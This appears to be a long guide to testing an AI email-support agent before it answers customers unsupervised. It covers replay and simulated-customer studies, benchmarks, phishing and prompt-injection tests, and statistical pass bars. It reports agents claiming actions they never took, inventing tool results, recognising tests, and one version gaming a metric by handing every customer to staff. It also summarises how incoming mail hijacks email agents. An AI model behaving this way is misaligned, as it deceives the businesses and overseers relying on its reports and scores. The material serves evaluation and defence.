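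GPT-5.2 is also old by now. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The wholesaler can easily repeat the labelling test by giving the candidate 200 complete live threads and 200 replayed ones and asking it to label each as real or a test. If it labels far more of the replayed threads as tests, something in the replay is revealing that they are tests. Recognition probably matters little when forecasting misread delivery dates, but a good deal when forecasting claims of work the agent never did.

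### Nubank's eleven versions

Nubank's study, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), measures live performance by customer satisfaction. It describes an agent that looks up a card's delivery status, works out what went wrong and can order a replacement. The team tested successive versions on real or simulated conversations before release. Judges recorded whether the agent had made particular mistakes, such as failing to check the delivery data or to collect a full address.

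The live measure was a net promoter score. Immediately after a support conversation, Nubank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service, and the score is based on their answers. Gupta and colleagues plot versions V0 to V10 by how much the average failure rate fell and the score rose compared with V0. V8 and V10 improved most on both measures, with failure rates down roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and scores up 37 points. V6 barely improved on either.

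Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that offline improvements will translate into live ones. They do not report a correlation coefficient, and they measure every change against V0, which gives them ten comparisons. Even if the correlation were 0.8, ten independent points would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

The versions aren't independent, either. V0 could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions added delivery tracking, card replacement and better instructions, all of which customers would obviously like. A correlation across these versions shows that the judges noticed large improvements, but not that they could pick the better of two versions with the same tools and slightly different instructions, which is the choice the wholesaler will face most often.

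The study makes one closer comparison, between versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 version made fewer mistakes on every measure except conciseness, and also did better with live customers. But it had first needed a new instruction to look up customer data before replying, because it followed instructions more literally than GPT-4.1.

Nubank also used the offline scores to reject weak versions before release. This spared customers some bad service, but nobody knows how the rejected versions would have done in live use, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the judges wrongly rejected a good one.

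On conversations that the team had held back for testing, the judges' accuracy ranged from 73% to 89% across the four kinds of mistake with published results. It was lowest for whether the agent had checked the delivery data, where always giving the more common answer would have been right 57% of the time. It was highest for address collection, but that figure is based on about 27 conversations. Errors in individual verdicts partly average out when comparing versions, but not when looking for a single email with a wrong date, so the same judges would be much less useful for that.

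Across Nubank's other agents, customer satisfaction did not rise in proportion to the fall in mistakes. Satisfaction with its debt-management agent rose by 40 points, though failures fell by only 3.5 percentage points. For its credit-limit agent, failures to use the customer's account details fell by about 15 percentage points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. The wholesaler therefore can't use a better replay score to calculate how much happier its cafés will be.

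Gupta and colleagues point out that satisfaction is also easy to raise by passing difficult customers to staff and scoring only the rest. That probably doesn't explain the gains for the card-delivery agent, because the share of customers it served without staff help rose by 29 percentage points. Timing is a more serious problem for the wholesaler. A café owner may give a prompt, friendly reply top marks on Tuesday and find out on Wednesday that the delivery date was wrong.

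In addition to using offline scores, Gupta and colleagues started each new version on 1% of conversations and then increased its share. Nubank has since tested how well it can screen new versions using simulated customers.

### From chat traffic to a mailbox

The wholesaler can copy OpenAI's method but can't assume the same accuracy. The ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attachments, as well as all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from other companies' software, which would include the wholesaler's email agent.

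In OpenAI's study, the new model also replaced a very similar one. The old model had written the earlier replies in each conversation, and its live record was available for comparison. In the wholesaler's first replay, the earlier replies come from clerks, who write differently and sometimes settle matters by phone. The wholesaler also has no earlier agent to replay, so it can't yet measure its test-environment error. The clerks' error rates aren't a good forecast of the agent's, since a clerk is unlikely to invent a lookup and an agent is unlikely to forget an email.

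OpenAI tested only the next reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, which is mildly encouraging for emails that need only one answer. But their judge looked for faults within a single reply, so it could miss problems that arise across several individually acceptable emails, such as an agent asking for the same photo twice in a refund thread.

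The wholesaler's small sample is another obstacle. OpenAI says its replay can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the wholesaler takes four years to receive that many. In 3,750 test messages, even the tripling of invented tool results, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, would be a rise from about two cases to eight. Calculator hacking, at its actual rate, would appear about once. The wholesaler can check its forecasts only for more common mistakes, such as wrong delivery dates.

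The wholesaler can check the replay's forecast as soon as the agent is drafting replies to live mail. Suppose the replay found wrong dates in 2% of order-status replies. At 80 such messages a day, the agent will write about 1,600 drafts in 20 working days, and about 32 of them should contain a wrong date. The wholesaler writes that figure down in advance, then counts the wrong dates in the drafts before clerks correct them, using the same checks as in the replay.

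If the wholesaler finds 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation. It then replays the agent on the same 1,600 messages. A result near 60 means the mail has become harder since the period the forecast came from, so the next replay should use newer messages. A result near 32 means the replay is easier than the live system, and the wholesaler should fix that before trusting another score.

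## Experiments with simulated correspondents and constructed mail

A simulated correspondent replies to what the agent wrote, so a thread can continue after the agent has departed from the record. The exchange is less realistic, however, because the agent is dealing with a language model's imitation of a café owner.

### How a simulated café owner works

For the oat milk thread, the wholesaler would give the simulated owner a goal (get £36 back), a fact (two crates in order 5120 arrived leaking) and a photo to send if the agent asks for one. If the agent refuses the refund outright, the owner can object.

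The simulation also needs rules about what information each part receives. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a report on the customer-service agent at Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta, describes a simulator that splits each test case into four parts. The simulated customer gets a goal, some initial knowledge and a set of reactions, each available only after the customer has seen something specific. A separate program holds the order records and carries out the agent's tool calls. The agent gets only its normal instructions and tools, and only the grader gets the answer key.

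Suppose the records show that a meal was delivered, but the customer never received it. The simulated customer can dispute the delivery only after learning that the records show one. If the agent never looks up the order, the dispute never comes up, and the grader judges what the agent did instead. Without this restriction, the customer might mention the disputed delivery in the first message, revealing what the agent should have found by looking up the order.

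In this simulator, only a completed action changes the records. If an agent writes "I have refunded you" without calling the refund tool, the records show no refund. The simulator can also move its clock forward, so that a refund review finishes between two messages. This would be useful for email, where a thread may last for days.

Email customers also often don't answer at all. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), models play mailbox owners and are instructed to follow the real owners' past habits. They choose whether to reply, start a new thread or do nothing, then decide when to check their mail next. A simulated café owner needs the same choices. If it always replies within a minute, the test won't show what the agent does when a café ignores its request for a photo.

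### Simulated customers are too easy

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks from a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback.

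*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than real users recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent could therefore do well in simulation and still serve some of the wholesaler's customers badly.

*Screen Before You Serve* gives detailed figures for Nubank's card-delivery agent:

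| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| Conversations with at least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of messages | 3 | 6 |

A quarter of the simulated conversations ran to the limit of eight customer messages. Almost a quarter of the real ones contained only one.

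Simulated correspondents can make a test easier by including details that real people might leave out. A real café owner might write "oat milk leaking again, 2 crates", while a simulated one also gives the order number and delivery date, so the agent doesn't have to find out which order leaked.

Seven Nubank experts also read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, without the tool calls, and tried to tell which were which. They identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones, so the simulated customers sometimes fooled the experts despite writing too much.

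### Nubank's four versions

A simulated customer may be good enough for ranking agents even if it is unrealistic. Nubank tested this with four versions of the card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. It took 1,000 real conversations with each version and generated 250 simulated ones. Its main simulator, a commercial product called Snowglobe, plays the customer and generates the results of the agent's tool calls, keeping them consistent within a conversation. For comparison, Nubank built a simple simulator from two prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one for the customer and one for the tools.

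The same judge then checked all the conversations for five kinds of mistake. The table shows the average failure rate.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| V2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| V3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| V4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked V4 best and V2 worst, but it swapped V1 and V3. Its scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there are only four versions. Snowglobe put five of the six pairs in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

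The sizes of the simulated differences are less reliable than the ranking. V2 looked 22.5 percentage points worse than V1 in simulation but was only 2.9 points worse with real customers. V3 was clearly better than V1 with real customers, but Snowglobe didn't show a clear difference between them.

The simple simulator ranked the best version last, and its scores correlated at -0.09 with the real ones. It used a strong model and had much the same background information as Snowglobe, so a good model and a sensible prompt are not enough. The wholesaler can check its own simulator by having it answer the clerks' archived emails, then comparing its replies with the cafés' real ones. If real owners leave out the order number half the time and simulated owners always include it, the simulator needs to be corrected.

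### What the live tests add

Nubank next used simulation to develop a successor that handles a broader range of card requests. The company compared versions by how often the agent transferred customers to staff unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The next three did so more often, in 28.8% to 34.0%, and the last did so in 16.0%.

Nubank then ran a live A/B test of the new agent against the old card-delivery agent. The share of sessions completed without a request for staff was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 5.7), and its net promoter score was 36.7 points higher.

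The test doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. The new agent could handle more kinds of requests than the old one, which customers would probably like however Nubank had developed it. To measure the simulator's effect, Nubank would have needed a third agent with the same scope as the new one, developed without the simulator. Nubank also published no live comparison between the first and last versions of the new agent.

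Nubank later tested a narrower change, replacing GPT-5.2 with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It chose Qwen after running more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of the agent. In simulation, Qwen left fewer conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% versus 37.6%) but failed far more often to look up information it needed (35.2% versus 2.4%). The developers revised its instructions to reduce this fault before the live test. In that test, the share of sessions completed without staff rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

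Here simulation found a good replacement and a fault to fix first, though Nubank again published no live results for the rejected configurations.

Simulation probably also saved time. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes on average, and each version of the new agent took 4.4 days, compared with 21.2 days for each version of the old agent. The team's experience with the first agent may explain part of that difference.

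Nubank's simulation never touched the real card systems, so it couldn't reveal slow responses or unintended changes to records.

### Simulation, inspection and live comparison at Keeta

Keeta put simulation into a longer sequence when it replaced GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model for after-sales service in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. Each new version went through four steps:

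1. It handled 559 simulated cases, built from current company policy and then frozen.
2. Other models inspected the resulting conversations decision by decision, and an independent review had to confirm each bad case.
3. It served part of the live traffic while GPT-5.4 served the rest.
4. A person approved or refused full release.

The first two steps test for different faults. A simulated case passes if the agent took the required actions, did nothing forbidden and left the records in the right state. An agent can do all that and still tell the customer something untrue, which the inspection is meant to catch.

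Jiang and colleagues score each version by averaging the share of cases passed and the share without a confirmed bad case. A new version must score at least as high as the one it replaces. The live column shows the share of customers giving four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same period.

| Version | Cases passed | Bad cases | Combined score | Live satisfaction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
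| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | -4.57 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | -8.02 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | -4.87 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | -3.13 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The combined score rose with every version, and satisfaction eventually reached GPT-5.4's level. Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant, so the new model is best described as performing about as well as the old one.

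The changes between versions were less consistent. From V0 to V1, the combined score rose by 1.1 points while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0. Some of that may be chance, because few customers left ratings in the early periods. Across all six versions, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.71 between the combined score and the gap. This is close to Nubank's figure, and both are based on very few versions.

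One discarded version shows why Keeta needed both offline measures. Its bad-case rate was only 1.88%, lower than V5's, because it had learned to hand customers to staff in its first reply, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases. The average score exposed this extreme failure, but it can hide smaller differences. GPT-5.4 averaged 96.10, almost the same as V5, although it passed more cases (96.8%) and its bad-case rate, 4.60%, was more than twice V5's.

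Jiang and colleagues call their simulator "a modeled world, not a digital twin" and have not yet measured how closely it resembles live traffic. They treat the bad-case rate as a lower bound because the inspection can miss faults. The wholesaler can copy the order of the steps without relying on Keeta's numbers. Each step is slower or riskier than the one before, so it makes sense to reject weak versions early.

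### A benchmark built on an invented mailbox

A business can also consult benchmarks, which compare models on fixed tasks using constructed mail. *EmailBench* has 206 tasks in 16 categories, set in an invented mailbox of 65 messages with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. Each model attempted every task once, with 46 tools and at most 15 rounds of work.

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
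| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.8% |
| o3 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.9% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 completed eight of nine folder tasks and 73% of those that involved writing messages, but 36% of message-reading tasks and two of twelve that changed the calendar. It completed 38% of tasks that involved one kind of data, such as messages alone, and 17% of those that involved three.

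Some results cast doubt on the test itself. Sonnet 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks labelled easiest but 42% of those labelled intermediate. It also did better on the 54 tasks for which the set-up lacked a tool or the right mailbox (48%) than on the other 152 (28%). A judge was the only grader for 43% of those 54 tasks, compared with 13% of the rest, so lenient grading may partly explain the difference. The mock mailbox also doesn't fully show the agent's changes, so if the agent moves a message and then checks, it may find the message in its old place.

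*EmailBench* also tests a different job. Its tasks are requests from the mailbox's owner, such as arranging a meeting from an email thread, whereas the wholesaler's agent would follow standing instructions and respond to whatever cafés and suppliers write. All eight models are out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current agent could do with the wholesaler's mail.

### The same request in different words

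Most benchmarks word each task in only one way, but customers don't all write alike. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, reworded tasks from three existing benchmarks without changing what the user wanted. One consists of questions about archived Enron emails, another of conversations with an assistant that uses office tools, and the third of email tasks in a mock workplace. The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate with the original wording and the change in percentage points for each rewording.

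| Wording | Enron questions | Office-tool conversations | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | -3.2 | -22.4 | -10.7 |
| Formal | -1.0 (not significant) | -13.9 | -12.2 |
| Emotional | +0.5 (not significant) | -8.7 (not significant) | -8.5 |
| Indian English | -3.9 | -14.7 | -1.9 (not significant) |

Indirect wording, which hints at a request instead of stating it, was the only style that reduced success on all three benchmarks. It also reduced success for two other models, though not always significantly.

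The agents mostly failed by omitting required actions rather than by taking incorrect ones. In the office-tool conversations, indirect wording cut the share of required actions they took by 11 percentage points, and formal wording cut it by 10. Neither significantly changed the rate of incorrect actions. On the email tasks, formal wording raised the share of runs in which the agent used no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%.

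Suppose a café owner writes, "The shelf where my oat milk should be is looking rather bare." A clerk would look up the order, but an agent might file the message as small talk.

An agent can also fail because its search tool doesn't find the right information. When Chen and colleagues padded the Enron questions with irrelevant chatter, success fell by an average of 26 points across three models using a search tool that matches words. With a better tool, GPT-5.6 Terra lost only 3 points. If the wholesaler's agent often misses the right help article for long emails, replacing the search tool may help more than replacing the model.

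These figures are not estimates for customer mail, because the rewordings were instructions to an assistant and the Indian English came from a program that applied as many dialect features as it could. Even a plain, shorter wording lowered scores by 9 points in the office-tool conversations, so some of the losses there may come from rewording in general.

Constructed versions are more useful for rare messages, because a replay on real mail already includes the wordings that cafés use most. If the archive contains two legal notices, staff can write ten more, some blunt and some indirect, and check that a clerk would escalate them all.

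### Hostile mail

Some senders use phishing emails to trick the reader into giving away information or opening a harmful link, and an agent that can reply may do what they ask. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, counted an email as detected if the agent chose to report, archive or ignore it, or to unsubscribe. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or if it drafted an unsafe reply.

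Six agents detected every phishing email from public collections and complied with none. The results were very different when the researchers adapted new emails to each agent:

| Agent's model | Detected | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

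Withstanding emails adapted to one agent doesn't guarantee safety against others. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed about a third of the emails adapted to Qwen.

Tan and colleagues tested nine more agents on emails that were not adapted to any particular agent. Four agents detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five detected 91% to 100%, but each also reported one to five of the nine genuine emails as phishing. A wholesaler using such an agent would soon miss invoices from real suppliers.

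Each of these rates comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails. An agent that catches 80% of such emails would catch all of 11 about one time in twelve, so even a perfect score leaves an agent's true catch rate very uncertain. The test also covered only single messages, and it recorded the agents' chosen actions without carrying them out.

Incoming mail can also contain instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) used incoming messages to hijack all 63 deployed email applications they tested, and 22 vendors have formally acknowledged the risk.

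### A rate that attackers choose

The archive is a poor guide to how often such attacks will succeed. Cafés ask about their orders because they need milk, so they would ask about as often whoever was answering. Attackers, however, can adjust the number and wording of their messages to do more of whatever works. The archive also dates from when clerks answered the mail, so it may contain no attacks aimed at a language model. The spam filter may have deleted other attacks before anyone could save them.

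*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared recorded and adaptive attacks on agents that read web pages. Recorded attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them in response to the agent, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. These figures don't transfer directly to email, but the wholesaler would also underestimate its risk if it replayed old fraud attempts and used their success rate as its estimate for next year.

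If one fake bank-details request arrives each year and the agent falls for 1% of such requests, the wholesaler would expect one loss in a hundred years. If attackers then find an approach that works 30% of the time and send 20 messages a year, the wholesaler would expect six losses a year. The archive would be the same in both cases because it ends before the attackers change their behaviour.

Tests with hostile mail are still worth running, and the testers should be able to revise their attacks after seeing how the agent responds. A successful attack reveals a fault to fix before the agent gets more autonomy. If every attack fails, the agent may still be vulnerable to attacks the testers didn't try. The wholesaler therefore also needs limits on the agent that hold even when an attack succeeds, such as giving it no tool that can change bank details.

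## How many clean messages a pass bar requires

For mail whose senders aren't trying to exploit the agent, such as order-status questions, the wholesaler can set the pass bar as a number of messages handled without a serious failure. That number needs to be higher than most people would guess, because an agent that handles ten messages without a serious failure could still fail seriously on a quarter of the next thousand.

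### What a clean run rules out

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a serious failure on every message, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it handles n messages cleanly is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25.9%, the chance of ten clean messages is 0.741¹⁰, or 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that remains possible, they solve:

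(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

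| Clean messages | Highest failure rate still possible | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Lowering the failure-rate limit tenfold requires about ten times as many clean messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight widely used AI test suites with these figures. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to rule out 0.1%.

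Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, but they point out that 25.9% is not the chance that the eleventh action will go wrong. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. Even so, ten trials can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

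When the agent does fail on some messages, the bound comes from the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For k failures in n messages, it is the value of p that solves:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of n. Statisticians call the resulting limit the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound, and spreadsheet software can calculate it. The textbook plus-or-minus formula is unsuitable because after a clean run it gives a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested methods of both kinds on simulated data. With fewer than 50 texts and a high success rate, the textbook 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The exact interval always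 contained it at least 95% of the time.

### Promoting the agent for order-status mail

The wholesaler wants to let its drafting agent send order-status replies, which would move the agent to level 2 for that category. It will promote the agent if the test rules out a serious-failure rate of 0.5% or more. It can require a test with no serious failures, or run a longer test that allows one or two.

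| Serious failures allowed | Messages needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

An agent that fails more often than the limit allows has at most a 5% chance of passing any of the three tests. The tests differ in how often a good agent fails them. An agent that fails on one message in a thousand, a fifth of the limit, still fails the shortest test almost half the time.

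The wholesaler has 1,500 order-status test messages. If the agent handles them all cleanly, the upper bound on its serious-failure rate is 0.20%. The bound rises to 0.32% with one serious failure, 0.42% with two and 0.52% with three. Three failures are therefore too many to pass, even though the observed rate is only 0.2%.

Allowing a failure makes sense only if the wholesaler would promote the agent unchanged after seeing it. If the agent sends one café's invoice to another, staff will want to fix the cause, and the repaired agent is a new version that needs a new test. Allowing no serious failures may therefore be the practical choice. An allowance is more useful for ordinary errors, such as wrong delivery dates. If the limit for those is a 2% error rate, the agent could make 20 of them in the 1,500 messages and still pass.

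The wholesaler has to choose the number of failures allowed before the test. Suppose it plans to test 598 messages, sees one failure and extends the test to 947 because the longer version allows one. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration.

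The closer an agent's failure rate is to the limit, the more messages are needed to show that it falls below it. If the observed rate is 0.25%, the wholesaler needs about 2,400 messages to rule out a true rate of 0.5%. If it is 0.4%, the wholesaler needs about 14,000, or most of a year's order-status mail. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software trained by trial and error, recommends enlarging a test only while early results suggest the system can still pass. For the wholesaler, improving an agent with a 0.4% failure rate would be a better use of time than measuring it more precisely.

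These figures also assume that graders find every serious failure. If a judge finds only 80% of them, the wholesaler needs about 750 clean messages instead of 598.

### Messages that fail together

The formulas treat every message as an independent test, but one broken-down lorry can prompt thirty emails, and an agent that misreads the carrier's notice may get all thirty wrong. Messages from the same café also share habits, such as quoting an invoice number instead of the order number.

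Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result on one message reveals nothing about the customer's others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m messages per customer, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five messages per customer and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2. A test of 3,000 messages then counts as about 1,360 independent messages, and the 1,500 order-status messages count as about 680. The wholesaler needs roughly 1,320 clean messages to match 598 independent ones.

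Kaur warns that this method is approximate, because the divisor corrects the variance of an average rather than the chance of a clean run. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between customers, calculates that chance directly. For 1,500 clean messages from 300 customers, with the same correlation, it gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. The effective sample size gives 0.44%, and assuming independence gives 0.20%. All three are below the wholesaler's 0.5% limit, but the beta-binomial bound leaves just over half the safety margin that assuming independence does.

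The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and published values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the true margin of error on one reading test was three times the margin calculated by treating the questions as independent, because many questions shared a passage. The questions therefore carried about a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would. On another reading test, the margin grew by 10%.

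The wholesaler will have too few serious failures to estimate its own correlation from them. It could instead use wrong delivery dates, which are more common, though the two kinds of error may cluster differently. The number of customers matters too. When Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each, correcting for correlation alone gave intervals that contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Also correcting for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

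Testing one message per café would remove the correlation within cafés, but it would give a café that writes once a year as much weight as one that writes every day. It also wouldn't help with the lorry, whereas drawing the sample from more weeks would.

Results from repeated runs of the same message are correlated, so they provide less evidence than results from new messages. Sixty messages run ten times each give 600 results, but at the correlation in *Who Gets Named*, they provide only as much evidence as about 180 independent results.

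### Testing one version after another

A 5% chance of passing a bad agent adds up over repeated tests. Suppose the wholesaler tests ten versions, each on a different set of 598 messages, and every version fails on exactly 0.5% of messages. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The wholesaler would then promote a version that passed by luck, and could easily believe that rewriting the instructions had worked.

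Ten versions is not many. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) draws on records of 574 benchmark runs for a single analytics agent. Those runs tracked the agent's quality and were not promotion tests, but they show how often a team may retest an agent it is still improving.

Tuning the agent on the test messages distorts the result more than chance does. If staff rewrite the instructions to fix six serious failures in the 1,500 messages and the next run is clean, the 0.20% bound doesn't apply, because staff fitted the agent to those messages.

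The best remedy is a fresh holdout, a set of messages that nobody has used to improve the agent. The wholesaler can test its rewrites on the tuning messages, choose one, and run it once on the holdout. If that version fails, the wholesaler needs a new holdout. At 80 order-status messages a day, 598 new ones arrive in about eight working days, and the 1,320 needed to allow for correlation take just over three weeks.

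If the wholesaler expects to make ten attempts, it can also divide the 5% evenly among them. Each attempt then gets 0.5%, so the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.005 and the required clean run grows from 598 messages to 1,058. This keeps the overall chance of passing a bad version at 5% or less, provided the wholesaler stops after ten attempts.

Waiting for a long enough streak is a bad rule, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually have one. In Taneja and Weber's system, each rejection sets the count back to zero. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, exactly at the limit, needs an average of 3,807 approvals to reach 598 clean ones in a row. They treat this as extra work for staff, but it also means that, at 80 messages a day, the agent would be promoted after about 48 working days on average.

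Staff may still want to look at the results every day and stop as soon as they are convincing. An ordinary test doesn't allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to get a false positive in the end. They use sequential tests, which remain valid whenever the tester stops. For the wholesaler, a simple one would work like this:

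1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean message, multiply the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.995, or about 1.004.
3. After each serious failure, multiply it by 0.001 ÷ 0.005, or 0.2.
4. Promote the agent if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 0.5%. If the agent's true rate is 0.5%, the score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An agent with a higher rate has an even smaller chance. A clean run passes after 747 messages, and each failure adds about 400. The wholesaler can stop this test at any time, but a clean run takes about 150 more messages than in the fixed test.

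Sequential tests save the most effort when the tester can also stop early because an agent is doing badly. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes checking whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A fixed test needs about 109 trials, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that companies already use such tests to decide on software releases.

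A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at one version's results but not for trying many versions, because each new version's test starts again at 1 and has its own 5% chance of a false pass. The messages also have to be a random sample. Zhou and colleagues let testers search for weak spots, but they say such a search can't measure average performance.

### Bars for categories and for confident answers

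Each category of mail needs its own count of clean messages. Suppose requests for invoice copies make up 2% of the mail, so the test set contains 75 of them. Even if the agent handles all 75 cleanly, its failure rate on these requests could still be as high as 3.9%, and its 1,500 clean order-status replies don't lower that figure. Collecting 598 invoice requests would take about seven months. The wholesaler can keep having the agent draft invoice replies for clerks to check, or accept a looser limit if mistakes do little harm.

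Taneja and Weber, whose company Pheo makes software that controls what agents may do, suggest setting a different limit for each kind of action. An agent would need 29 clean runs to edit documentation unattended (a 10% limit), 59 to run ordinary commands (5%) and 149 to change business logic (2%). Their software currently applies one threshold to every kind of action.

Testing several categories also makes it more likely that the agent passes one by luck. If the agent is exactly at the limit in six categories, the chance that it wrongly passes in at least one is about 26%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to keep the overall chance at 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Fixed sequence testing puts the categories in order beforehand, starting with the one most likely to pass, and stops at the first failure. Each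 category can then be tested at the full 5%. The wholesaler might start with order status and go on to opening hours and invoice copies, but if order status fails, the others can't pass in that round.

A business can also let an agent reply alone only to messages on which the agent is confident. The agent, or a separate model, gives each proposed reply a confidence score. Replies above a threshold go out, and clerks handle the rest. The pass bar then applies only to the messages the agent would handle alone. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues let an image classifier decline to answer and calculate its error rate only on the images it labels.

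This can change the result in either direction. If the agent has eight serious failures in the 1,500 messages but would have handed those eight messages to a clerk, the failures don't count against it. But if it would handle only 500 messages alone, then even with no serious failures among them, a failure rate of 0.6% is still possible, which is above the 0.5% limit. The other 1,000 shouldn't be counted as clean, because the agent never answered them.

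Staff also give the agent 20 chances to pass by luck if they try 20 thresholds on the same messages and keep the most permissive one that passes. With the Bonferroni correction, a clean run would need 1,196 messages above the chosen threshold. Fixed sequence testing needs fewer messages here too, because staff can start with a strict threshold and lower it until one fails. But a very strict threshold may leave fewer than 598 messages, so it would fail and end the sequence immediately. The wholesaler should use the tuning messages to pick a starting threshold that it expects to leave well over 598.

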